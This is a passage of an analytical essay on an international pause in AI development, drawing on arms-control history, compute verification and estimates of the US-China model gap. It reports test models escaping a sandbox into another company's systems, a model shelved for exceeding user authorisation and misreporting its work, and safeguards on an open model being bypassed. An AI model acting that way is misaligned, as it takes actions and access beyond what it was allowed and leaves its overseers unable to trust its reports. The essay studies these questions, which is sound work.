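A pessimist could make a better argument from 1961, when the Soviet Union prepared to resume nuclear testing while still negotiating a ban, and caught the United States unready. The Soviet Union probably did not test secretly during the halt. It made preparations, which were allowed, and then openly broke its promise. The United States would therefore have gained more from being ready to resume its own tests than from better detection of secret ones, which would have made no difference.

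The Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its germ program in 1971, the year before the convention opened for signature. Wasil and colleagues date the program from 1973, which could wrongly suggest that the ban prompted it. The case is strong evidence that a government may sign a ban it plans to break, but much weaker evidence that a ban leads a rival to race harder.

American officials and technology executives usually argue simply that any slowdown could hand China a decisive lead. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reported this as the main obstacle to a proposal Anthropic made in June 2026. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, supports the company's warning but thinks China's interest in safeguards is mostly an attempt to reduce the American advantage. Cold War cases cannot confirm or refute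 this judgment about China's current motives.

### The claim that rivals can hold back together

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says it would probably be good to slow the development of AI systems that could design their own successors, if that were possible. The company ruled out stopping alone, which it said would only change who was in the lead. Leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that fierce rivals had managed to limit weapons before.

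Anthropic's historical example was the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that such verification systems took decades to build, and that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". That treaty alone did not take decades, since talks began in 1981, though the negotiators did build on earlier agreements. The naval powers settled their 1922 treaty in under three months, partly because battleships were easy to count. The 1987 treaty is also an awkward example of success, because the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

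Clark is right that rivals have limited weapons, but this shows only that such limits are possible. CNAS describes arms control as the exception and says that states compete freely most of the time.

The Red Lines campaign asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviors and uses to prohibit. It assumes that even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. Its account of the Biological Weapons Convention is too generous. It places the negotiations at "the height of the Cold War", although 1972 was a year of détente, and it leaves out the Soviet violation. Nobody disputes the convention's proof that rivals can sign a ban, but it doesn't show that they will honor one. The omission weakens the precedent more than the campaign's proposal, which includes audits and an independent body to oversee them.

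The campaign's other main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* uses the same history to make a stronger argument, that the small number of nuclear states is a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread. But because the treaty let five countries keep their bombs, it is a poor precedent for the United States and China stopping their own AI work, though a good one for their agreeing to keep dangerous AI from others.

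The test bans would support the optimists' case better, because in 1963 both superpowers gave up open-air tests that their weapons designers still wanted. MIRI does cite the 1974 limit on underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses early 1963 as a warning. It opens with the single number that separated the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive ban, which the two countries failed to reach. Optimists who cite the narrower treaty that the superpowers signed instead should add that weapons development continued under it.

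Before American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that an agreement on AI would need mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. The history supports this fairly well. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not trust each other when they agreed to the test ban in 1963, and neither did the naval powers that capped their battleships in 1922. But an agreement based on self-interest may last only as long as the interests behind it, as Japan showed in 1934 when it gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty.

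#### What Asilomar is evidence of

Calls for an AI moratorium often resemble the biologists' pause of 1974. Vermeer points out the parallel with a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The letter asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than the leading model of the day, but no leading laboratory did.

Supporters of an AI pause cite Asilomar as evidence that researchers can recognise a danger early, stop, and write rules before anyone is hurt. The biologists did all of this, but no government had promised anything, so it was not restraint between states. Asilomar does show that competing laboratories can hold back together, which makes it more relevant to AI companies than to the US and Chinese governments. Even for companies the comparison is poor, because the biologists had to publish their work to benefit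 from it, while an AI company can profit from a model without explaining how it made it.

### What the systematic studies found

Several researchers have compared AI with older technologies more methodically, instead of choosing one case to support a conclusion.

| Study | What it covers | What it emphasises | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Weapons limits from ancient times to the present | A weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people find it | Limits on particular military uses, since a ban on all of them is probably infeasible |
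| Vermeer | Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering | Shared norms, physical things to control, and cooperation between government and industry | Different rules for different kinds of AI |
| Wasil and colleagues | Five agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports | Verification | Inspections, technical staff and shared benefits for members |
| Hatz | 43 works that use nuclear history | What the comparison is for | Continued use of the analogy, even where the technologies differ |

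The CNAS findings are the hardest for optimists about a pause to answer. CNAS finds that a weapon's military value matters more than any other factor in whether a ban succeeds, and that most successful bans concern weapons that were not very effective. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have mostly given up using chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. If advanced AI is as useful as its developers expect, governments will be reluctant to give it up. But CNAS studied military applications, and a government might think differently about a system it feared it could not control.

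Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, concludes that no single precedent fits AI. He would consider a system like the one for nuclear technology if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he prefers the model used for genetic engineering. This distinction is sensible, but people arguing about a pause disagree about which kind of AI the next generation of systems will be, and the distinction doesn't settle that.

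Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and they blame its absence for the Soviet violation. Their own cases, however, suggest that inspectors may be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding the first evidence. Defectors exposed the Soviet program. Iran was subject to international nuclear inspections when it ran a secret program, but an exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed it in 2002. Inspectors were then able to confirm the charge, which led to sanctions and eventually to a deal. Other governments must also be willing to act on the proof. In Syria, inspections did not stop the government from using chemical weapons, and Russia protected it at the Security Council.

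The paper also repeats the doubtful claim that the Soviets had prepared germ weapons for intercontinental missiles, which makes the violation look more dangerous to the United States than it probably was.

Other researchers have since looked at narrower problems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how eight treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, end. None of them sets conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, and their exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. Someone proposing to pause AI "until it is safe" therefore cannot copy an ending from any of them. The biologists' pause of 1974 comes closer because it included a planned review.

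Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than governments can design rules. This is another difference from the test halt of 1958, which no private company could have ended.

### How the analogies mislead

Most of the works that Hatz reviewed acknowledge differences like these. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it has uses throughout the economy, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the dangers of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Critics say these differences make the nuclear comparison useless. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases are not closely matched. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against repeating plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

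Her reply works best when the analogy is used to supply concepts or widen the range of proposals. Using a historical case as a warning requires it to resemble the AI case more closely than she allows. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning only if China would see an American proposal on AI much as Stalin's government saw that plan. Her selection of works also favours her conclusion, since she included only those that drew lessons from nuclear history, and people who find the analogy worthless seldom write such works.

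Pessimistic analogies can also do harm, because a government that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat first. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), warns that leaders who treat AI as an arms race intensify the competition and encourage unsafe work.

### Stopping a technology before it exists

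Unlike treaties on nuclear weapons, which came after Hiroshima, a ban on superintelligent AI would have to come before anyone had built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges this difference and offers as a precedent the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The precedent is not a close one, because militaries had already developed such lasers, and CNAS notes that the protocol still allows lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, with a similar effect in battle.

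Other early bans have the same weakness. The superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 or on the seabed in 1971, but they already had missiles in silos and submarines that worked better. The 1972 treaty on missile defences is a stronger candidate, because an effective defence might have upset the nuclear balance. But both countries had already started building defences, the treaty let them keep some, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

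The physicists' effort to keep fission research secret was the clearest attempt to hold back a decisive weapon before it existed. Hatz cites a study that found the effort had limited or ambiguous success at best, and the United States built the bomb within a few years.

No case here shows states stopping a strategically decisive technology before someone had demonstrated it. This counts against a ban on superintelligence, though less heavily than it seems. Few technologies have looked decisive in advance, and the atomic bomb was developed during a world war. If people abandoned such a technology early enough, historians might never learn that it would have been decisive.

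The objection also applies less to a pause on today's AI, which has already shown military value. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in April 2026. It is still uncertain how much more powerful the next systems will be. American officials faced a similar uncertainty in 1958, when they knew what a hydrogen bomb could do but disagreed about what they would gain from more testing.

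## Whether a breach of an AI pause would be seen and what it would gain

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work, which outsiders have some chance of noticing. A better training method may start with a few researchers and little equipment. An AI pause might have to cover both. In the past, governments mostly kept promises about things as conspicuous as the chips but broke several about things as easy to hide as early work on a training method.

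### What outsiders could see

Most proposals for checking an AI pause start with compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would start by locating the chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Later, a chip's rough location could be determined from its response times to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow.

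Inspectors would need to know what a data center's chips are doing as well as how many there are. Each center would therefore keep a register of its work, and inspectors would check samples of it. A center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of those hours, 360,000 remain unexplained, and someone has to judge whether that is enough for a forbidden training run. If a treaty forbids smaller runs, fewer hours can go unexplained. Checking a sample may also mean repeating the work on computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

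According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm both that declared work follows the rules and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. The paper describes six ways of gathering evidence.

| Source of evidence | What it could show | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip has done | Proving that a chip matches its published design; older chips may need replacing |
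| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the data fit the declared work | Confirming that a group of chips did only that work |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Predicting how much power a given task should use |
| Whistleblower programs | Hidden projects and false declarations | Effectiveness depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
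| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Effectiveness depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence agencies | Evidence on any of these points | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect a determined state could get around the first three methods until research makes substantial progress. The last three need less preparation, and the Soviet germ program suggests they matter, because satellites had provided only hints of the program before Pasechnik's defection proved it existed. Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblowers and interviews highly, and think most of the other methods in their survey need years of development.

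The proposals also try to solve a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in older treaties: inspectors learn things unrelated to the treaty. The problem is acute with AI because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model, whereas a foreign inspector who saw a battleship's drawings did not have the ship. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that check whether a model, its data and its code comply with the rules without revealing any of them. If those devices worked, a government would have less reason to refuse them. A treaty could then treat refusal itself as a violation, though Iraq's obstruction after 1996 shows that a government may refuse for other reasons.

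Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, and that no comparable measurement reveals in advance what harm an AI system might do. Verification proposals start with chips and electricity because these can be physically measured, but the measurements show only how much computing someone did, not what model resulted or whether it is dangerous.

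Even developers do not always see what their own models do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found out only a week later, although it had full access to its own computers. A foreign inspector is unlikely to get that much access.

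Interwar battleships are the closest precedent for AI chips, the part of AI that inspectors can see. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could learn what the chips compute, just as rival navies could count hulls but not weigh them. However, a ship's weight stays the same, so a dockyard could check it years later. A chip's work changes from hour to hour, and without a trustworthy log, an inspector may learn nothing about what it computed months earlier. The same chips may also be used to train a forbidden model one day and serve customers the next. This makes them more like a vaccine plant's fermentation tanks, which can also be used to make biological weapons, than like naval guns.

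Small-scale research is even harder to observe. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The nearest precedents are the germ laboratories and the recombinant DNA pause, which had opposite results.

### What a halt on training would leave running

The 1958 test halt stopped explosions, but weapons designers kept working. During a halt on training large AI models, companies could likewise still run the models they already had, build software around them, train small models, look for better methods, and stockpile chips. They might also be able to improve old models with further training, depending on how the rule treated it. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, but they say later agreements may have to cover further training and everyday use.

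MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to close most of these gaps. It bases its limits on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Operations in the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Free |

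Any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. The upper limit on training operations would be about a quarter of what was used for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

Even this limit would weaken with time, because better methods produce more ability from the same computing. Suppose improved methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a lawful run of 10²⁴ operations would produce the ability that takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. MIRI's researchers expect improvements of this sort, so they would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Of everything the treaty covers, such research would be the hardest to observe and computing the easiest. Interviews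 and whistleblowers would be among the ways of checking compliance with the research ban.

A narrower halt would be easier to check, but it could lead to a burst of progress once it ended. AI researchers who thought the halt was temporary would probably build up a backlog of ideas, as the American working group of 1958 expected weapons designers to do. If chip factories also kept running and the world's stock of chips doubled during the pause, the first training run afterwards could be twice as large as any before it, with years of new methods to try out.

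OpenAI has paused some of its AI development while continuing other work. It stopped new training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune. In August it postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that building and testing stronger models inside the company carries growing risks of its own, so holding back a public release is not enough.

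A halt on large AI training runs would differ from the 1958 halt on nuclear tests in two ways, one making it more restrictive and the other less. Designers used nuclear tests to learn whether a weapon worked, but the weapons themselves were made in factories. A large training run produces the model itself, so halting training would prevent new models from being made. On the other hand, existing AI models could still be used to design better ones during a halt, whereas the warheads stockpiled in 1958 could not help anyone design new weapons.

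### How long a lead would last

Suppose Arden's AI is *G* months ahead of Brell's, so Brell would need *G* months at the normal pace to reach Arden's current level. Arden stops development, while Brell continues at a fraction *f* of the normal pace. After *t* months, Brell has made *ft* months' worth of progress, and Arden's lead has shrunk to *G* − *ft* months. The lead reaches zero when *t* = *G*/*f*.

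| Arden's lead at the start | Lead gone if *f* = 1/4 | If *f* = 1/2 | If *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 32 months | 16 months | 8 months |

An *f* of 1 describes a one-sided halt that Brell openly ignores. MIRI's researchers assume this kind of halt when they estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A quarter of the normal pace is more like a secret program under a mutual pause, where Brell has fewer chips and fewer people. People who disagree about whether "a pause" would give up the lead may be thinking of different columns of the table.

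Arden's lead also depends on how quickly it resumes training. Suppose it discovers the breach after *L* months and needs another *R* months to restart, while Brell, with nothing left to hide, goes at full speed. Arden's remaining lead is then *G* − *fL* − *R*. With a six-month lead, a quarter-speed breach and discovery after a year, Arden has lost three months by the time it discovers the breach. If it restarts in two months, it is still one month ahead. If it takes eight, about as long as the United States took to resume atmospheric tests after September 1961, it ends up five months behind. In this example, Arden loses far more of its lead to the slow restart than to the year of undetected cheating. The calculation somewhat understates Arden's position, since Brell would probably need time to reach full speed too.

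A side can lose its lead without losing everything. Suppose the system that both sides fear is 12 months of normal work away for Arden and 18 for Brell. At a quarter of the normal pace, Brell passes Arden after two years but needs six to reach that system. A fairly slow inspector may be enough if a breach would gain only a modest lead, but if the next step would be decisive, the temptation to cheat is much greater and the inspector has to be quicker, as in the earlier calculation of how detection delays affect cheating.

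The best precedent for what a breach would gain is the Soviet test series of 1961, whose new designs could not become weapons in time to affect the Berlin crisis. A breach of an AI pause would involve much less of this delay, because a developer that has trained a model can copy it onto every suitable computer it owns without setting up a production line or fitting it to a missile.

### How large the gap is now

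Nobody outside the companies and governments concerned knows *G*. Public estimates mostly compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often treat the gap between closed and open-weight models as the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that open models were six to seven months behind in cyberattack skills in October.

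Other estimates of the gap depend on the tests and models used. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the cyber gap was narrowing. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found that the general gap between American and Chinese models was widening, although The Decoder noted that independent measurements showed it roughly constant and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a larger gap on those with secret questions. Epoch AI has also compared the two countries, counting closed Chinese models as well as open ones.

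| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open and closed models, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
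| The same | Open and closed models, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Some of the disagreement about the gap comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. The measured gap grows by a day every day until the next release and then drops, so a single reading can easily mislead. Estimates in percentages also mislead, because a difference of a few points on a test sounds small but may take months to make up. Caixin Global (2026), for example, reported a Stanford finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart.

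The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and America. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, further back than its Chinese rival. All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A government's real position depends on its companies' best unreleased model and on how many chips it has to run that model. The true gap between the countries is larger than the public one if American companies are holding back more progress than Chinese companies, and smaller if they are holding back less.

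The gap is also weak evidence of how well a follower would do without a leader. Epoch AI's analysts have asked whether Chinese and open-model companies keep up partly through distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the discussion among its publications). To the extent that they do, a Chinese company might quickly catch up with a leader that had stopped, then slow down because it would have no better model to copy. The simple formula assumes that *f* is the same before and after the company catches up.

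In one recent case of a leader holding back, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders of important software, because the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. About five months later the Chinese company Zhipu had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with comparable skills. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also judged the model highly capable at cyber tasks.

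In the meantime, defenders with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's one-sided restraint therefore gave defenders a few useful months but did not stop its rival, Zhipu. Zhipu did not exploit that restraint in the sense used here, because Anthropic limited who could use its model but kept developing new ones, and Zhipu would presumably have built GLM-5.3 anyway.

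### When AI does the research

The formula keeps *f* fixed, but AI may make it rise. If Brell's models can do part of its researchers' work, each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose Brell's secret program runs at a quarter of the normal pace for six months, at half for the next six, and at the full pace after that. It gains 1.5 months of progress in the first half-year and 3 in the second, so it erases a six-month lead after 13.5 months instead of 24. With a few more doublings, *f* would pass 1, and the secret program would be moving faster than the whole open industry did before the pause.

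Early discovery matters much more in that situation, because the second half-year of cheating harms Arden twice as much as the first. MIRI's researchers think that AI systems doing AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years, so they want the halt to begin before such systems exist. According to OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the prospect calls for "extreme caution".

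Automated research may not favour a party that breaks the pause. Automated researchers and the experiments they propose both need chips, so a program small enough to escape notice could run fewer of each. If the shortage of chips is what limits its progress, more capable models may not raise *f* much.

Arden may also make progress during the pause. If the pause forbids only large training runs, Arden can lawfully use its own models, which are better, to look for better methods. If Arden advances at a fraction *g* of the normal pace, its lead shrinks by *f* − *g* months each month. With the rival at half the normal pace and the leader at a quarter, erasing a six-month lead takes 24 months, rather than the 12 it would take if the leader made no progress. If Arden's permitted research is as fast as Brell's forbidden research, the lead never closes. But two countries making rapid progress through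 automated research would not really be pausing, and anyone who wants the halt because of what such research might produce would consider it a failure.

None of the older technologies could help design its own successor. Designers learned something from building a hydrogen bomb, but they still had to design the next one themselves.

### Who would have to stop

Governments built the battleships and the bombs, so a government could stop by ordering its own navy or laboratories to do so. But private companies lead AI, as Fujimoto and Benz emphasise, and they have investors, competitors and paying customers. Caixin Global, citing the Stanford report, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

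Companies can hold back a model without being ordered to. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in ChatGPT the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

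This was real restraint, and it presumably cost OpenAI money. But it applied to one product, and a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is not a very good product. When Nixon renounced germ weapons, he likewise gave up something his own officials did not prize. OpenAI kept developing models and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not match its earlier pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the first Astra model and would stop internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. Anthropic said that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were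 slowing some releases but "neither is stopping". Both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

There is no sign that Anthropic exploited OpenAI's pause by speeding up. It may have been right about its safeguards, though outsiders can't easily judge that. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check its own models. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. AI companies face a pressure that Khrushchev did not face from Sakharov, because their employees can resign and take their skills to a competitor.

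The closest precedent is in biotechnology, where firms voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines while Congress was deciding whether to regulate them. AI companies are in a similar position now. They have all signed a letter on "pacing" the technology, and OpenAI has said it will work for international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop". But Genentech and its rivals had hardly anything to sell when they accepted limits, and the limits soon loosened. An AI pause would mean that some of the world's best-funded companies stop improving their main product, perhaps for years.

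A pause would affect customers less than investors if existing models stayed in service, as MIRI's draft intends. Civilian demand would still make a breach harder to detect, because it gives every large data center a legitimate use.

Other countries would have to join a pause eventually. MIRI's researchers think that a pause by the United States and China alone would last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. France tested nuclear weapons in 1960 during the halt, but it was so far behind the powers in the Geneva talks that its tests were more an embarrassment than a threat to anyone's position. By contrast, the countries behind the United States and China in AI could buy or download much of what they lack.

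In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

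The incident channel resembles the hotline of June 1963, but Washington and Moscow agreed to the hotline just after Kennedy had halted atmospheric tests, when treaty talks were already arranged. In Shenzhen, neither president publicly offered to stop training any AI models.
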